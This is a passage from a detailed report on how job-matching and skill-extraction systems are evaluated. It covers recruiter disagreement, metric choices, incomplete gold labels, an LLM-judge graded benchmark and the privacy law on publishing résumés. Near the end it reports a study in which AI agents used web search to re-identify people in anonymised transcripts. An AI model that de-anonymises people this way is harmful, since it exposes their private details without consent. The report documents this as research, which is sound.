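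Yang and colleagues also trained a simple word-counting model on the platform's labels. Given only the job description, it scored about 63%, better than any of the language models. The labels therefore seem to depend partly on the vacancy, perhaps because some employers are easier to satisfy than others.

### How far do recruiters agree?

Without written guidelines, recruiters often disagree about the same résumé, so one recruiter's judgement is not a very safe gold label.

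The interview-practice company interviewing.io asked 76 technical recruiters to judge about 30 software engineers' résumés each. In *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, Lerner and Bergman report that two recruiters who read the same résumé agreed on whether to interview the candidate 64% of the time. The recruiters said yes to 62% of candidates, so chance alone would produce agreement about 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²), and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.24. The recruiters also estimated each candidate's probability of passing a technical interview, and two recruiters' estimates for the same person differed by 41 percentage points on average. A system that agreed with one recruiter's labels 64% of the time would do as well as another recruiter.

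A study by Kickresume, which sells résumé-writing tools, found higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.49, according to HRreview's *Research finds that recruiters are not consistent when reviewing resumes*. But when the recruiters were shown a résumé they had already approved, they approved it again only 40% of the time, according to Employee Benefit News' *Recruiters are choosing resumes more randomly than you think*. That rate could still be well above chance if they approved few résumés overall.

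Choosing between two candidates is not much easier. In *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (Slaykovskiy, Zvegintsev and colleagues, 2025), eight recruiters picked the better of two LinkedIn profiles for a search query. Individual recruiters agreed with the majority 53% to 74% of the time. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because each recruiter's own vote counted towards the majority. The researchers work for Pearch.ai, whose search tool ranked first among the four they compared.

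Their results also show that noisy labels can still be useful. The four tools ranked in the same order whether the votes came from all eight recruiters, from the four who agreed most with the majority, or from a language model. Disagreements about individual candidates can average out over hundreds of comparisons, as long as the recruiters don't share a bias.

Agreement between raters also varies by occupation. In *CareerCorpus*, a set of annotated résumés, the correlation between raters was 0.89 for clothing jobs and 0.35 for accountants.

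Written guidelines make a large difference to how well annotators agree. For *Competence-Level Prediction and Resume & Job Description Matching Using Context-Aware Transformer Models* (2020), annotators sorted applicants for clinical research jobs into levels of seniority or marked them as unqualified. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.16 without guidelines and 0.61 after five rounds of writing and revising them. Yang and colleagues' annotators, who also shared guidelines, reached 0.86 on 125 résumé-job pairs.

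I would not read these higher figures as evidence that recruiters agree after all.

Annotators use guidelines to decide what to count, so two teams with different guidelines could label the same résumé differently even if each team had high internal agreement, as measured by kappa. Recruiters at work may have no such guidelines.

Disagreement between graders can also be interpreted in different ways. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), three people graded 80 pairs of hiring brief and candidate profile. Two of them agreed less with the third (a kappa of about 0.68, with partial credit for near misses) than with each other. The paper attributes this to the third grader's idiosyncratic standards, but with only three graders, it is hard to tell whether that person's standards were idiosyncratic or reflected a reasonable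 difference of opinion.

Agreement between a recruiter and a system means much less if the recruiter has already seen the system's answer. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) reports that recruiters' recorded values differed from a system's in 39 of 927 cases (96% agreement). But the recruiters saw each prediction before confirming or changing it, and the paper rightly does not call the result accuracy.

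### One dataset, several possible results

A single labelling choice can alter a study's result. For example, a public résumé-fit dataset on Hugging Face has 8,000 pairs of résumé and job description, each labelled Good Fit, Potential Fit or No Fit. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) used it to test four models that score a résumé from 0 to 100. The study merged Good and Potential into one class, Fit, which accounted for 902 of the 1,759 test pairs.

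The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Fit pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that is not a fit. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and the four models scored between 0.520 and 0.647.

To see what merging the labels can do, suppose a model scores four résumés like this:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| Potential Fit | 90 |
| Good Fit | 80 |
| Good Fit | 70 |
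| No Fit | 60 |

If Good and Potential both count as a fit, every fit outscores the No Fit résumé, so the AUC is 1. If only Good counts, the Potential résumé at the top of the ranking becomes a wrong answer. Each Good résumé then outscores the No Fit résumé but not the Potential one, and the AUC falls to 0.5, which is no better than chance. Either choice is defensible, because an employer with five applicants will want to see the potential fits, while one with 500 probably won't.

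Merging also raises the score that a random ranking would get. On average, 57% of the résumés for each job were Fit, so five résumés picked at random would have a precision of about 0.57. The weakest model, Laya, had a precision of 0.599 in its top five, which is close to chance.

Researchers also have to decide how to clean the résumé text. The source had replaced candidates' names with a female placeholder, such as "Jessica Claire", which would have suggested to a model that every candidate was a woman. Ul Haq and colleagues removed the placeholder, changed pronouns to "they" and repaired words that the replacement had garbled. They also dropped duplicate pairs and pairs with conflicting labels. A team that used the raw files would test its models on different text and a different set of pairs under the same dataset name. Neither team could study how models respond to the candidates' real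 names, because the source had removed them.

Another problem is that about 99.8% of the résumés overlap between the training and test sets in the dataset's official split, according to the documentation for CareerLens, a student project. The project made its own split to avoid this. A model trained on the official split could recognise a test résumé from its training data, where it was paired with a different job. The overlap matters less for Ul Haq and colleagues because they used the training pairs only to choose each model's cut-off between Fit and Not Fit, which does not affect AUC.

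### Why the scores cannot share a table

F1 depends on the proportion of good matches in the test. *Enhancing Person-Job Fit for Talent Recruitment* (2018) evaluated a matching model on successful and failed job applications, after randomly discarding failures until each job had equal numbers of both. The dataset in *Person-job fit estimation from candidate profile and related recruitment history* (2022) has 12,112 successful applications and 38,354 failed ones. A system that accepts 80% of successful applications and 20% of failed ones would have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.80 on a test with equal numbers. With the 2022 proportions, the same system's precision would drop to 0.56 and its F1 to 0.66.

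AUC does not depend on those proportions, but it depends on which wrong answers the researchers include. A task in EHR-Bench shows how much this choice can matter. Language models had to decide whether two jobs were similar. When the jobs came from different occupational categories, all 12 models rejected at least 99.5% of the dissimilar pairs. When the jobs came from the same category, the models labeled between 77% and 95% of the dissimilar pairs as similar. A test that used only pairs from different categories would make any of these models look nearly perfect.

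Studies can also use the name "AUC" for different calculations. EHR-Bench's scoring code uses it for balanced accuracy, which equals AUC when a model answers only yes or no. But Ul Haq and colleagues computed AUC from scores between 0 and 100, so their models could earn credit for ranking one candidate above another even when they would accept both.

nDCG and MAP depend most on the size of the pool being ranked. In one EHR-Bench task, models rank about eight jobs for a candidate, only one of which is correct. A random order has an expected nDCG of 0.37, simple word matching scores 0.89, and the best language model scores 0.97. In PJB, systems search 197,674 résumés, and a random order would score almost zero. A model built specially for recruitment has an nDCG of 0.21 there, which may well be more impressive than the 0.97 in EHR-Bench. Wang and colleagues warn against ranking scores for searching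 a whole collection alongside scores for reordering a short list. MAP scores from different years of TalentCLEF are not comparable either, because the organisers changed the task between editions.

Two measures can disagree about which model is better, even on the same data, so a paper that reports only one gives an incomplete comparison. *SKILLMATCH* (Decorte, Van Hautte and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models recognise related skills, such as HTML and CSS. Sentence-BERT, a general-purpose model, beat the older Word2Vec at separating related pairs from unrelated ones, by 0.876 to 0.844. But Word2Vec was better at ranking a skill's partner above all the other skills in the test, by 0.187 to 0.145.

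### Has anyone re-run the published models?

The most direct way to make results comparable is to rerun the published models under one protocol. Researchers have done this for recommender systems in general, software that suggests films or products, for example. *When Newer is Not Better* (2023) reports that they could not reproduce the results of several neural models, and that neural models failed to beat most simpler, traditional methods.

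No equivalent study of job-person matching models seems to exist. Wang and colleagues point out that most research in the field uses proprietary data. Repeating the 2018 evaluation would require the same application records.

Yang and colleagues ran five language models on both the public EHR-Bench and a company's private recruitment data, using the same task definitions and scoring. The models finished in the same overall order on both. But when two models were compared on a single task, the same model did better on both datasets in only 78 of 120 comparisons (65%), where chance alone would give about half. An employer using the public scores to choose a model for one task could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

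## What happens when most correct answers are missing from the test data?

Even when researchers agree on a taxonomy and a task, they can mark good answers wrong because nobody has checked most of the possible answers. House, one of the skill extraction test sets that De Lange and colleagues include in WorkRB, has 262 queries and 13,891 possible skills, or about 3.6 million pairs. An annotator who judged one pair every ten seconds would need about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. Annotators instead mark a few skills per sentence, and the scoring program treats the rest as equally wrong.

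Annotators may also stop looking once they find a suitable entry. According to Decorte's documentation, annotators for the Tech test set matched phrases from an earlier dataset to ESCO entries. *Skill Extraction with ESCO skills* explains that annotators for the TechWolf set assigned skills to whole sentences. Neither method requires them to search for near-duplicates, and ESCO has many. The skill list in *Skill extraction Tech graded*, a newer version of the Tech set, has separate entries for "CAD software" and "CADD software", and for "AJAX" and "Ajax Framework". If an annotator picked only one entry from such a pair, a system that returned the other would get no credit.

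### Two systems with the same average precision

Suppose a sentence has one gold label and two systems both rank it first. Both have an average precision of 1, whatever else they return. Now suppose someone grades the top three results of each system from 0 (nonsense) to 4 (correct). The skill extraction competition described in TechWolf's *RecSys-HR 2026* (2026) uses the variant of nDCG with gains of 2^grade − 1, again divided by log2(rank + 1):

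| Rank | Divisor | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | grade 4, gain 15 | grade 4, gain 15 |
| 2 | 1.58 | grade 3, gain 7 | grade 0, gain 0 |
| 3 | 2 | grade 2, gain 3 | grade 0, gain 0 |

System A's total is 15 + 7/1.58 + 3/2, or about 20.9, and System B's is 15. If A's order is the ideal one, A has an nDCG of 1 and B has 15/20.9, or about 0.72. With the plain grades as gains, B would have scored 0.58. The exponential version raises B's score because it gives the top grade so much weight.

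### How word matching passes for understanding

Missing labels lower some systems' scores more than others, because the labels that annotators do provide tend to share words with the sentence. Veys and colleagues found that in Tech, the full name of the skill appears word for word in the sentence for 13.9% of grade 4 skills, compared with 0.03% of grade 1 skills. A system that looks for shared words can therefore find many gold labels, and the nonsense it also returns lowers its score only a little.

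*Surface Matching in Skill Recommenders* (Veys, De Lange and colleagues), a paper accepted at the 2026 RecSys conference on recommender systems, connects this problem to how developers train embedding models. Developers give the model sentences paired with matching skills, and adjust it until each sentence's vector is close to its own skill's vector and far from those of other skills. If matching pairs usually share a word, a model can do well in training by relying on shared words without learning what they mean.

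Veys and colleagues list some of the resulting mistakes from a system in the competition. It suggested "operate cutting equipment" for a sentence about a "cut-over", a switch from one computer system to another, and "computational fluid dynamics" for Microsoft Dynamics, a family of business software.

The *Surface Matching* team used an LLM judge to flag nonsense among the results that annotators had not labelled, and checked the judge against human labels. They then made two changes to the training data, adding correct pairs that share few words and wrong skills that share words with the sentence, so that the model could not rely on shared words alone. Veys and colleagues report that the nonsense rate fell from 11.5 to 9.5, but MAP also fell, from 44.9 to 43.1 on a scale of 100. A developer who looked only at MAP would have kept the original model, even though it returned more nonsense.

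Neither change is large. *Surface Matching* states in its abstract that the new training preserved ranking performance, while the later report on the competition presents the same kind of result as evidence that MAP penalises better models. A drop of 1.8 points is small enough to support either description, but MAP did not reflect the improvement in either case.

### The four questions behind a grade

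*Surface Matching* sorted results into three classes: positive, acceptable and nonsense. "Acceptable" proved too broad, because it covered near misses, vague umbrella skills and correct skills that annotators had overlooked. For the 2026 WorkRB Challenge, Veys and colleagues replaced these classes with five grades.

Asking a person or a language model for a grade from 0 to 4 tends to produce inconsistent answers. The organisers instead had an LLM judge answer up to four yes/no questions in a fixed order, and the first "no" decided the grade. Their example is a House sentence for which a human annotator had chosen "use CADD software":

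| Question | Grade if the answer is no | Skill that stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Does the skill belong to the same broad occupational field as the sentence? | 0 | design hair style |
| Does the sentence mention or directly imply the activity? | 1 | test materials |
| Is the skill specific and central enough to be core to the sentence? | 2 | use ICT systems |
| Does it mean the same as an existing gold label? | 3 | design engineering components |

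A skill that passes all four questions gets grade 4, as "use CAD software" does here. The human gold labels get grade 4 automatically. "Design engineering components" is a correct skill that the annotator had not marked, so under the old binary scoring it counted as much against a system as hairdressing did.

The organisers reworded the questions several times. For a sentence about project management in general, the judge at first rejected "manage ICT project" at the second question, which gave it grade 1. But the activity was present and only the level of detail was wrong, so the organisers changed the instructions to leave the level of detail to the third question. They also added a rule that mentioning "a modern programming language" does not count as mentioning Python.

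The challenge had 2,159 validation and test queries and 13,891 skills, which makes about 30 million pairs, too many to sensibly judge even with a language model. An embedding model therefore picked the 2,000 skills closest to each query, and the language model graded only those 4.3 million pairs. Every other skill got grade 0 unless it was a human gold label.

This shortcut kept 96.6% of the gold labels within the 2,000, but it made some odd mistakes, such as ranking the skill "Java (computer programming)" 3,681st for the query "java reactis web-services". The shortcut may miss a larger proportion of the correct skills that no annotator marked, because those have fewer words in common with the sentence and are probably harder to find.

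The organisers ran the judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, on a single Nvidia machine. On the test data, a second model from another developer also had to answer yes to the third and fourth questions for a skill to keep a grade of 3 or 4. It lowered the grade of 6,449 of the 31,557 pairs it reviewed, about one in five. Outsiders can download both models, but not LinkedIn's in-house judge.

Five test sets came out of this process:

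| Test set | Test queries | Skills per query with grade 2 or higher | Skills per query with grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 261 | 22.7 | 2.7 |
| Tech | 338 | 15.8 | 1.9 |
| TechWolf | 324 | 17.5 | 2.3 |
| SkillSkape | 500 | 27.6 | 3.2 |
| SkillNorm | 450 | 9.3 | 1.1 |

In every set, the judge found about eight times as many reasonable recommendations as skills with the top grade. Binary scoring had counted nearly all of the reasonable ones as errors.

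SkillNorm is a new normalisation test that the organisers designed to defeat word matching. Its queries are alternative names from ESCO that share few words with the preferred name, such as "manage gum conditions" for "provide periodontal treatment". To find them, the organisers reduced both names to sets of word stems, A and B, and calculated:

divergence = 1 − (stems in both A and B) / (stems in either)

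"Monitor crops" and "checking crop growth" share one stem out of four, so their divergence is 0.75, just above the minimum of 0.7.

Filtering for low overlap alone let in some bad pairs. For example, ESCO lists "appraise sizable goods" as another name for "assess seizable goods", apparently because of a typing error. The organisers therefore also required the two names to have similar embeddings. Of ESCO's 85,270 alternative names, 11,434 passed both filters, and the organisers sampled 500 of them for validation and testing.

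### Does the judge agree with a human?

Veys and colleagues checked the judge on 280 test pairs, with roughly equal numbers at each grade. A human expert and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger language model, each graded the pairs without the judge's answers. Neither had the gold labels needed for the fourth question, so the comparison merged grades 3 and 4.

The main statistic was quadratic-weighted kappa. It corrects for chance, as ordinary kappa does, but weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 3 against a 1 counts four times as much as a 3 against a 2. The judge's weighted kappa was 0.69 with the human and 0.73 with Opus. The judge and the human gave the same grade to 59% of the pairs and were within one grade on 90%. Ordinary kappa, which counts a one-grade difference as a complete disagreement, was only 0.43.

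The judge was more lenient than the expert, giving a higher grade on 29% of the pairs and a lower one on 12%. Veys and colleagues left the labels unchanged because a judge that is equally lenient toward every system does not change their order. That is reasonable for a competition, but it means the numbers of acceptable skills in the table above are probably too high.

The expert agreed with 34 of the 40 "nonsense" (grade 0) labels in the sample, or 85%, so six of those skills seemed at least plausible to a human. Opus agreed with 98%. With one expert and 40 pairs, it is hard to tell whether the judge and Opus made the same mistakes or the expert was unusually lenient.

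Splitting the decision into questions helped. When the same model gave the whole grade in one call, its weighted kappa with the expert was 0.62 if it also wrote a reason and 0.63 if it did not, compared with 0.69 when the decision was split. Only the first difference was statistically significant. But the average distance from the expert's grade was clearly larger in both cases, at 0.65 and 0.68 grades compared with 0.53.

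### What changed in the ranking

The organisers analysed 154 submissions from 39 accounts, after removing 61 that appeared to use publicly available answers. The winner, Maksim Silchenko of the National University of Singapore, had an average nDCG of 0.846 over the top 100 results across the five test sets. The organisers also entered ConTeXT-match, which scored 0.608. *Efficient Text Encoders for Labor Market Analysis* (Decorte, Van Hautte and colleagues, 2025) presents this embedding model as a cheaper and faster alternative to large language models.

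Four of the five test sets already had binary labels, so Veys and colleagues could score every submission on those both ways. Across all 154, the two orders were broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Among the twelve best teams, they were unrelated. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every possible pair of teams, is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

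Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.06. Twelve teams form 66 pairs, so about 35 pairs were in the same order in both rankings and 31 were in the opposite order, close to what chance would produce. The winner would have come 12th on MAP, and the team with the best MAP came 16th on graded nDCG.

Some of this disagreement was inevitable, because the twelve teams finished within 0.04 of each other and the test cannot reliably resolve differences much smaller than that. A comparison of two systems further apart is more convincing. MAP wrongly ranked one mid-table entry above the winner, by 0.553 to 0.536, although the entry's overall graded score was 0.131 lower. The entry had at least one nonsensical result in its top five on 15% of queries, compared with 4% for the winner, a difference that users would notice.

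On the four extraction tasks, the winner beat the baseline, ConTeXT-match, by 0.244 in graded nDCG (a 41% improvement) and by 0.075 in MAP (16%). Veys and colleagues take this as a sign that binary scoring hides most of the gap. However, a point of nDCG isn't equivalent to a point of MAP. The competitors were also trying to raise nDCG, and 11 of the 13 accounts whose code the organisers read had trained on the graded validation labels, so their lead was bound to be larger on that measure.

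Most of the difference came from nonsense (grade 0) results in the top 100. On average, the winner had 9 of these, the median submission had 17, the two trained baselines had 34 to 37, and BM25 had 79. BM25 found 36% of the grade 4 skills but only about 10% of those with grades 2 and 3, as one would expect if the gold labels favour word matching.

An average extraction query has about 21 skills with grade 2 or higher, so even a perfect top 100 consists mostly of grade 1 skills, which belong to the right field but do not appear in the query sentence. A grade 1 skill at rank 50 adds only 1/log2(51), or 0.18, to the total, but filling ranks 22 to 100 with such skills adds about 14, nearly as much as one correct answer in first place. A system can therefore gain a noticeable amount by improving the lower part of the list, even though few people would read 100 skills for one sentence.

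Systems could also score higher without using the query. The judge gave generic skills such as "work in a team" a grade of 3 or 4 on 10% to 36% of extraction queries, and almost never a 0. One participant calculated how often each skill scored well in the validation labels, added a bonus based on that frequency, and raised the average score by 0.023. The labels may be right, since most jobs involve teamwork, but the gain comes from knowing which skills are common rather than from understanding the sentence.

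### Missing labels in training

Incomplete labels also harm systems trained on them. Silchenko trained a small reranker on binary labels, and its graded nDCG fell by 0.076. In the part of the ranking that supplied the supposedly wrong answers, between 60% and 72% of them earned credit under the graded labels, so the model was learning to rank good answers lower.

Another team's score fell from 0.649 to 0.611 after similar training. Veys and colleagues also gave the starter kit to Claude Fable 5, which worked unattended after the competition closed. Its one attempt at training on binary-style data lowered its retriever's validation score from 0.642 to 0.605, and it dropped the approach. All three results use the judge's grades as the standard, and a judge and a reranker that are both language models may share errors. But the explanation does not depend on the exact grades. If annotators skip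 most of the correct skills, a developer who treats every unmarked skill as wrong will train on many correct skills labeled as wrong.

### How large did the models have to be?

Much larger than the baselines, at least among the systems that the organisers could measure. They added up the parameters of the different models in each system, for the 11 entries with readable code:

| System | Parameters, in billions | Graded nDCG |
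|---|---|---|
| Winner | 13.9 | 0.846 |
| Fourth place, the largest measured | 243.7 | 0.819 |
| Ninth place | 9.2 | 0.812 |
| Ten ready-made models combined | 18.3 | 0.634 |
| CurriculumMatch (baseline) | 0.11 | 0.629 |
| ConTeXT-match (baseline) | 0.11 | 0.608 |
| BM25 (baseline) | 0 | 0.225 |

The smallest entry had 4.6 billion parameters, 42 times as many as either trained baseline, and it also called an outside model of unknown size. By comparison, LinkedIn's production reranker has 0.6 billion parameters. An employment service wanting to process every new vacancy might find even the ninth-placed system expensive.

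Model size alone did not help much. Among the eight measured systems that scored above 0.80, the correlation between size and score was a weak 0.24, and the winner was less than a sixteenth the size of the largest. A ready-made 4-billion-parameter embedding model scored below both trained baselines on the validation data until its user added task-specific instructions and a reranker. A good reranker did not make up for poor retrieval either, as one team put a 35-billion-parameter model on top of BM25 and reached only 0.289.

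Combining methods worked. Every team that shared its code retrieved candidates in several ways and then reordered them. Most also used ESCO's descriptions and alternative names, but only four of the 13 used its hierarchy when ranking. The winner switched off features based on ESCO's attributes because they added just 0.001.

Nobody entered a system as small as the baselines, so the challenge cannot show whether a small model trained on graded labels would have done nearly as well. ConTeXT-match's score rose from 0.608 to 0.620 when the organisers retrained it with a better schedule, still without graded training data, which suggests that the baselines had some room to improve.

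### Checking a sample instead

*Evaluating ESCO skill classifiers* (Marconi, Baer and colleagues, 2025) uses sampling to test software at ADEM, Luxembourg's public employment service. The software reads a whole job advertisement and decides, for each ESCO skill, whether the job requires it. It therefore acts as thousands of yes/no classifiers, and testing each one properly would take far too long. The team instead judged a few advertisements per skill and averaged the results over groups of skills.

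Their first study tested ADEM's text-matching classifier, which searches for a hand-edited list of names for each skill. They sampled 102 IT advertisements and 306 digital skills. The skills were the 102 that the classifier found most often, 102 from the next 204, and 102 from the rest. For each advertisement, an annotator judged every sampled skill that the classifier had found (719 advertisement-skill pairs in total) and nine that it had not found.

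The skills that the classifier had not found need more weight, because the annotator saw so few of them. Take "SQL Server", which the classifier found in 5 of the 102 advertisements, correctly in 4. The annotator checked 3 of the other 97 and agreed that none of them required it. Each of those 3 stands for 97/3, or about 32, advertisements, so the estimated accuracy is:

(4 + 3 × 97/3) / 102 = 99%

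The classifier never found "hardware components", but one of the three advertisements checked required it. The classifier was therefore right about two of the three, which gives an estimate of 67%. Three advertisements are too few for a reliable estimate for any one skill, but the errors tend to cancel out in an average over 102 skills.

For the most frequently found skills, average accuracy was 87.3%, but average recall was 32.2%, meaning the classifier missed about two thirds of the cases in which a job required one of these skills. Accuracy stayed high because most jobs do not require most skills, and every skill correctly left out counts as a right answer. The classifier found Python and SQL almost every time, but usually found generic skills like "use IT tools" less than 10% of the time. In its summary of the study, the European Commission concludes that missed skills are a bigger weakness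 of these classifiers than wrong predictions. A test with only a few gold labels per sentence would have hidden much of that weakness, because nobody would have marked many of the missed skills.

In a second study, Marconi and colleagues compared the text matcher with a classifier built on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Three annotators judged all 4,025 pairs of 35 advertisements and 115 skills, and the majority decided each one. Any two annotators agreed on 87% to 90% of the pairs. To estimate uncertainty, the team randomly resampled the advertisements and skills 500 times, with repeats allowed, and measured how much the results varied.

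Among the 35 skills that at least one classifier found most often, text matching had significantly higher accuracy and recall than GPT-4o. For rarer skills there was no significant difference. This seems to conflict with the challenge, where BM25 scored far below the trained baselines. But ADEM's staff had spent a long time removing misleading names for common skills, while GPT-4o had no comparable preparation. The tasks also differ, because a yes/no classifier can return nothing when no words match, whereas BM25 had to fill 100 places for every sentence and filled most of them with nonsense. The result is weak evidence about current language models, which are much stronger than GPT-4o.

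The annotators' answers also indicate how incomplete ordinary labels are. Marconi and colleagues estimate that an average advertisement in their sample requires 262 ESCO skills. The number is high partly because many ESCO entries overlap or are very general. A job that needs SQL usually also needs "database", "use databases" and "use query languages", and nearly every IT job involves "use IT tools" and "plan".

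The estimate of 262 skills is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 to 517. About 186 of them come from the group of 13,290 skills that neither classifier ever found. The annotators checked 50 skills from this group, so each one represents about 266. They judged that 1.4% of the pairs in the group were real requirements, but this figure rests on only about 25 positive judgements.

Accuracy is almost meaningless for such rare skills, because a program that never found any of them would be right 98.6% of the time, with a recall of zero. Recall is more useful but harder to estimate, because it depends on finding enough real requirements in the sample.

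### Grading or sampling?

The two remedies suit different purposes. The challenge's graded labels work as a shared test, since anyone can download them and score a new system the same day without annotating anything. But the judge grades leniently, and anything outside the 2,000 candidates automatically gets a zero. The labels also cover only English queries and one version of ESCO.

Sampling suits an organisation that wants to test its own classifier on its own vacancies. Humans make all the judgements, the results come with a margin of error, and the sample includes skills that no system found. But what the humans check depends on what the tested classifiers returned. Marconi and colleagues had to annotate new data before they could test GPT-4o fairly, and they warn that nobody can properly evaluate another model on the same labels. This is a serious limitation for outsiders who want to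 compare systems, even though the team published the annotations from the second study.

A small random sample could also test the weakest assumption behind the graded labels. The judge has never graded about 25.7 million of the challenge's pairs, or roughly 11,900 per query. If just one in a thousand of these pairs deserved a grade of 2 or higher, the labels would be missing about 12 acceptable skills for an average query. For comparison, the judge found about 21 for an extraction query. Human annotators could estimate the actual rate by grading a few thousand randomly chosen pairs.

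## Why can employment records not simply be published?

Researchers can publish better labels for job advertisements because the advertisements are already public. Testing whether a system ranks people well requires records about people, most of whom wrote their résumés for a single employer or job centre. Publishing such records can expose someone even with the names removed, so European law restricts it. The companies that hold the records also have commercial reasons to keep them private.

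### What a useful record contains

In *JobHop v2*, Johary, Bied and colleagues (2026) extracted career histories from résumés held by VDAB, the public employment service in Flanders. For each job, they looked for the title, employer, city, start and end dates, type of contract, tools used and a description of the work. They also looked for education, languages and certificates. Someone testing a matching system would also want to know the pay for each job and the outcome of each application, which résumés seldom mention.

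| Field | Why a tester wants it | What it can give away |
|---|---|---|
| Employers, titles and dates | To see whether the system recognises relevant experience and seniority | Who the person is |
| Pay | To see whether a recommended job is a realistic next step | The person's income, and what an employer pays |
| Education | To check required qualifications | Approximate age, from the graduation year |
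| Location | To rule out impossible commutes | The town where the person lives |
| Application outcomes | To compare the ranking with what employers and candidates decided | Rejections, and a job search that the current employer may not know about |

### Deleting the name is not enough

Johary and colleagues print an invented résumé, modelled on VDAB's, with its direct identifiers (name, street, email address and phone number) masked. A reader can still see that the person is Belgian, was born in 1988, lives in Ghent, worked there as a junior developer at InnoSoft Ltd. from January 2016 to August 2020, and became a data engineer in Brussels in September 2020.

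Suppose that InnoSoft employed 60 people over those years. The other counts here are invented too:

| What the reader knows | People who still fit |
|---|---|
| Worked at InnoSoft between 2016 and 2020 | 60 |
| Was a junior developer | 15 |
| Left in August 2020 | 2 |
| Became a data engineer in Brussels in September 2020 | 1 |

A former colleague could identify the person in an employment record from memory, and a stranger could do so using public LinkedIn profiles. Either could then read the rest of the record, such as the person's pay or failed job applications.

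A publisher can make people harder to identify by removing employers and blurring dates, but dates alone carry a lot of information. If a record gives the start and end months of two jobs within a ten-year period, there are 120 months to choose from and about 8.2 million possible sets of four different dates. Rounding to quarters leaves 40 periods and 91,390 sets. The true variety is smaller because many jobs start in January or September, but it grows with each additional job and job title. Rounding also prevents a tester from distinguishing a job that lasted three weeks from one that lasted nearly three months.

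### How often does re-identification work?

Researchers usually measure uniqueness first, because people are easiest to find in a dataset when their combination of details is unique. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) cites a study in which three approximate points of time and place singled out 80% of phone users. A career is also a series of times and places. *Analysis and implementation of nanotargeting on LinkedIn based on publicly available non-PII* (2023) reports that professional skills can efficiently re-identify a LinkedIn user, although no single skill identifies anyone. This is a problem for matching research, which depends on lists of skills.

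To link a unique employment record to a name, an attacker needs a second source that contains both the name and some of the same details. For careers, the obvious source is LinkedIn.

*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022) tested whether LinkedIn profiles could be used to identify students in de-identified records from edX, an online course platform. People often list completed courses on LinkedIn, but the edX records also showed the courses they had failed. Among students who had earned certificates, 333 (2.1%) had failed at least one course and were unique on details that people commonly put in a résumé. The researchers paid $119.95 for a month's access to LinkedIn's recruiter tools and searched by hand for the profiles of 135 especially distinctive students. They identified three, with an estimated confidence of 90% to 95%.

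AI agents can now search the web for the people behind anonymised records. *AgentDoxx* (2026) gave such agents anonymised transcripts and web search, and counted only the names they proposed with high confidence. On average across the models tested, the agents correctly identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. When they named someone, they were right 90% of the time for professors and 48% for actors. According to the paper, professors are easier to identify because their university, research area and publications are all indexed online and together fit one person, while actors share each credit with a large cast.

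Both figures come from transcripts rather than résumés, so neither is an estimate for job applicants. But the gap between them suggests that a publisher who tests the protection on one occupation could badly underestimate the risk in another. The risk is probably highest for specialists with a public record of their work.

Testing a live hiring tool can expose people's personal data even if nothing is published. For *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), auditors recruited 94 graduate students and submitted their résumés to hiring tools. One tool, Humantic AI, followed the LinkedIn links in the résumés and imported names, photos and employment details that the résumés did not contain. The auditors had to de-identify the résumés before continuing, partly to stop the tool from linking students' email addresses to altered versions of their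 résumés.

### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The résumé from Ghent is still personal data with the name removed if someone could reasonably work out whose it is.

Under the GDPR, anyone who handles personal data needs one of six legal bases. These include consent, a task in the public interest, and the "legitimate interests" of an organisation, which it must weigh against those of the people concerned. None suits open publication very well. People can withdraw consent, but a publisher cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded. A public employment service may have a legal duty to match people with jobs, but that duty does not automatically cover publishing their employment histories. A company relying on legitimate interests would have to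 argue that its interest in a public test outweighs the risk to each jobseeker.

The GDPR also bars an organisation that collects data for one stated purpose from reusing it for an incompatible one. Someone who applied for a warehouse job in 2024 expected the employer to read their résumé and decide whether to hire them. Publishing that résumé in a benchmark that anyone can download for any reason is a very different use.

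Stricter rules apply to special categories of data. The definition accompanying artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* includes racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation. An employer may hold this information without having asked for it, because applicants volunteer it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined résumés in a huge dataset scraped from the web for machine learning. Some disclosed the applicant's disability status, race, background check results, or dependants' dates and places of birth. The researchers confirmed that many of the résumés described real people by finding a LinkedIn profile or news story with the same name and at least three other matching details.

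A program can delete a field called "disability". It will have more trouble with a sentence about captaining a wheelchair basketball team.

### When does masked data stop being personal?

Pseudonymised data has its direct identifiers replaced or removed, but someone with the missing information could restore them. Anonymous data no longer relates to an identifiable person, so the GDPR does not apply to it. Lawyers long disagreed about data that the sender could trace to a person but the recipient could not.

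The Court of Justice of the EU considered when pseudonymised data counts as personal data in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some of them, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the commenters beforehand. The Court held that pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for everyone. If pseudonymisation really prevents a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. Chiara (2025) calls this a relative approach in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the definitions are identical to the GDPR's, so the ruling also matters for private companies, according to Baker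 Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

The ruling may help an employment service that sends masked résumés to one university under contract, but it helps much less with open publication, because the recipients would include former colleagues, current employers and anyone with a search agent. The publisher would have to show that none of them could reasonably identify the people in the data.

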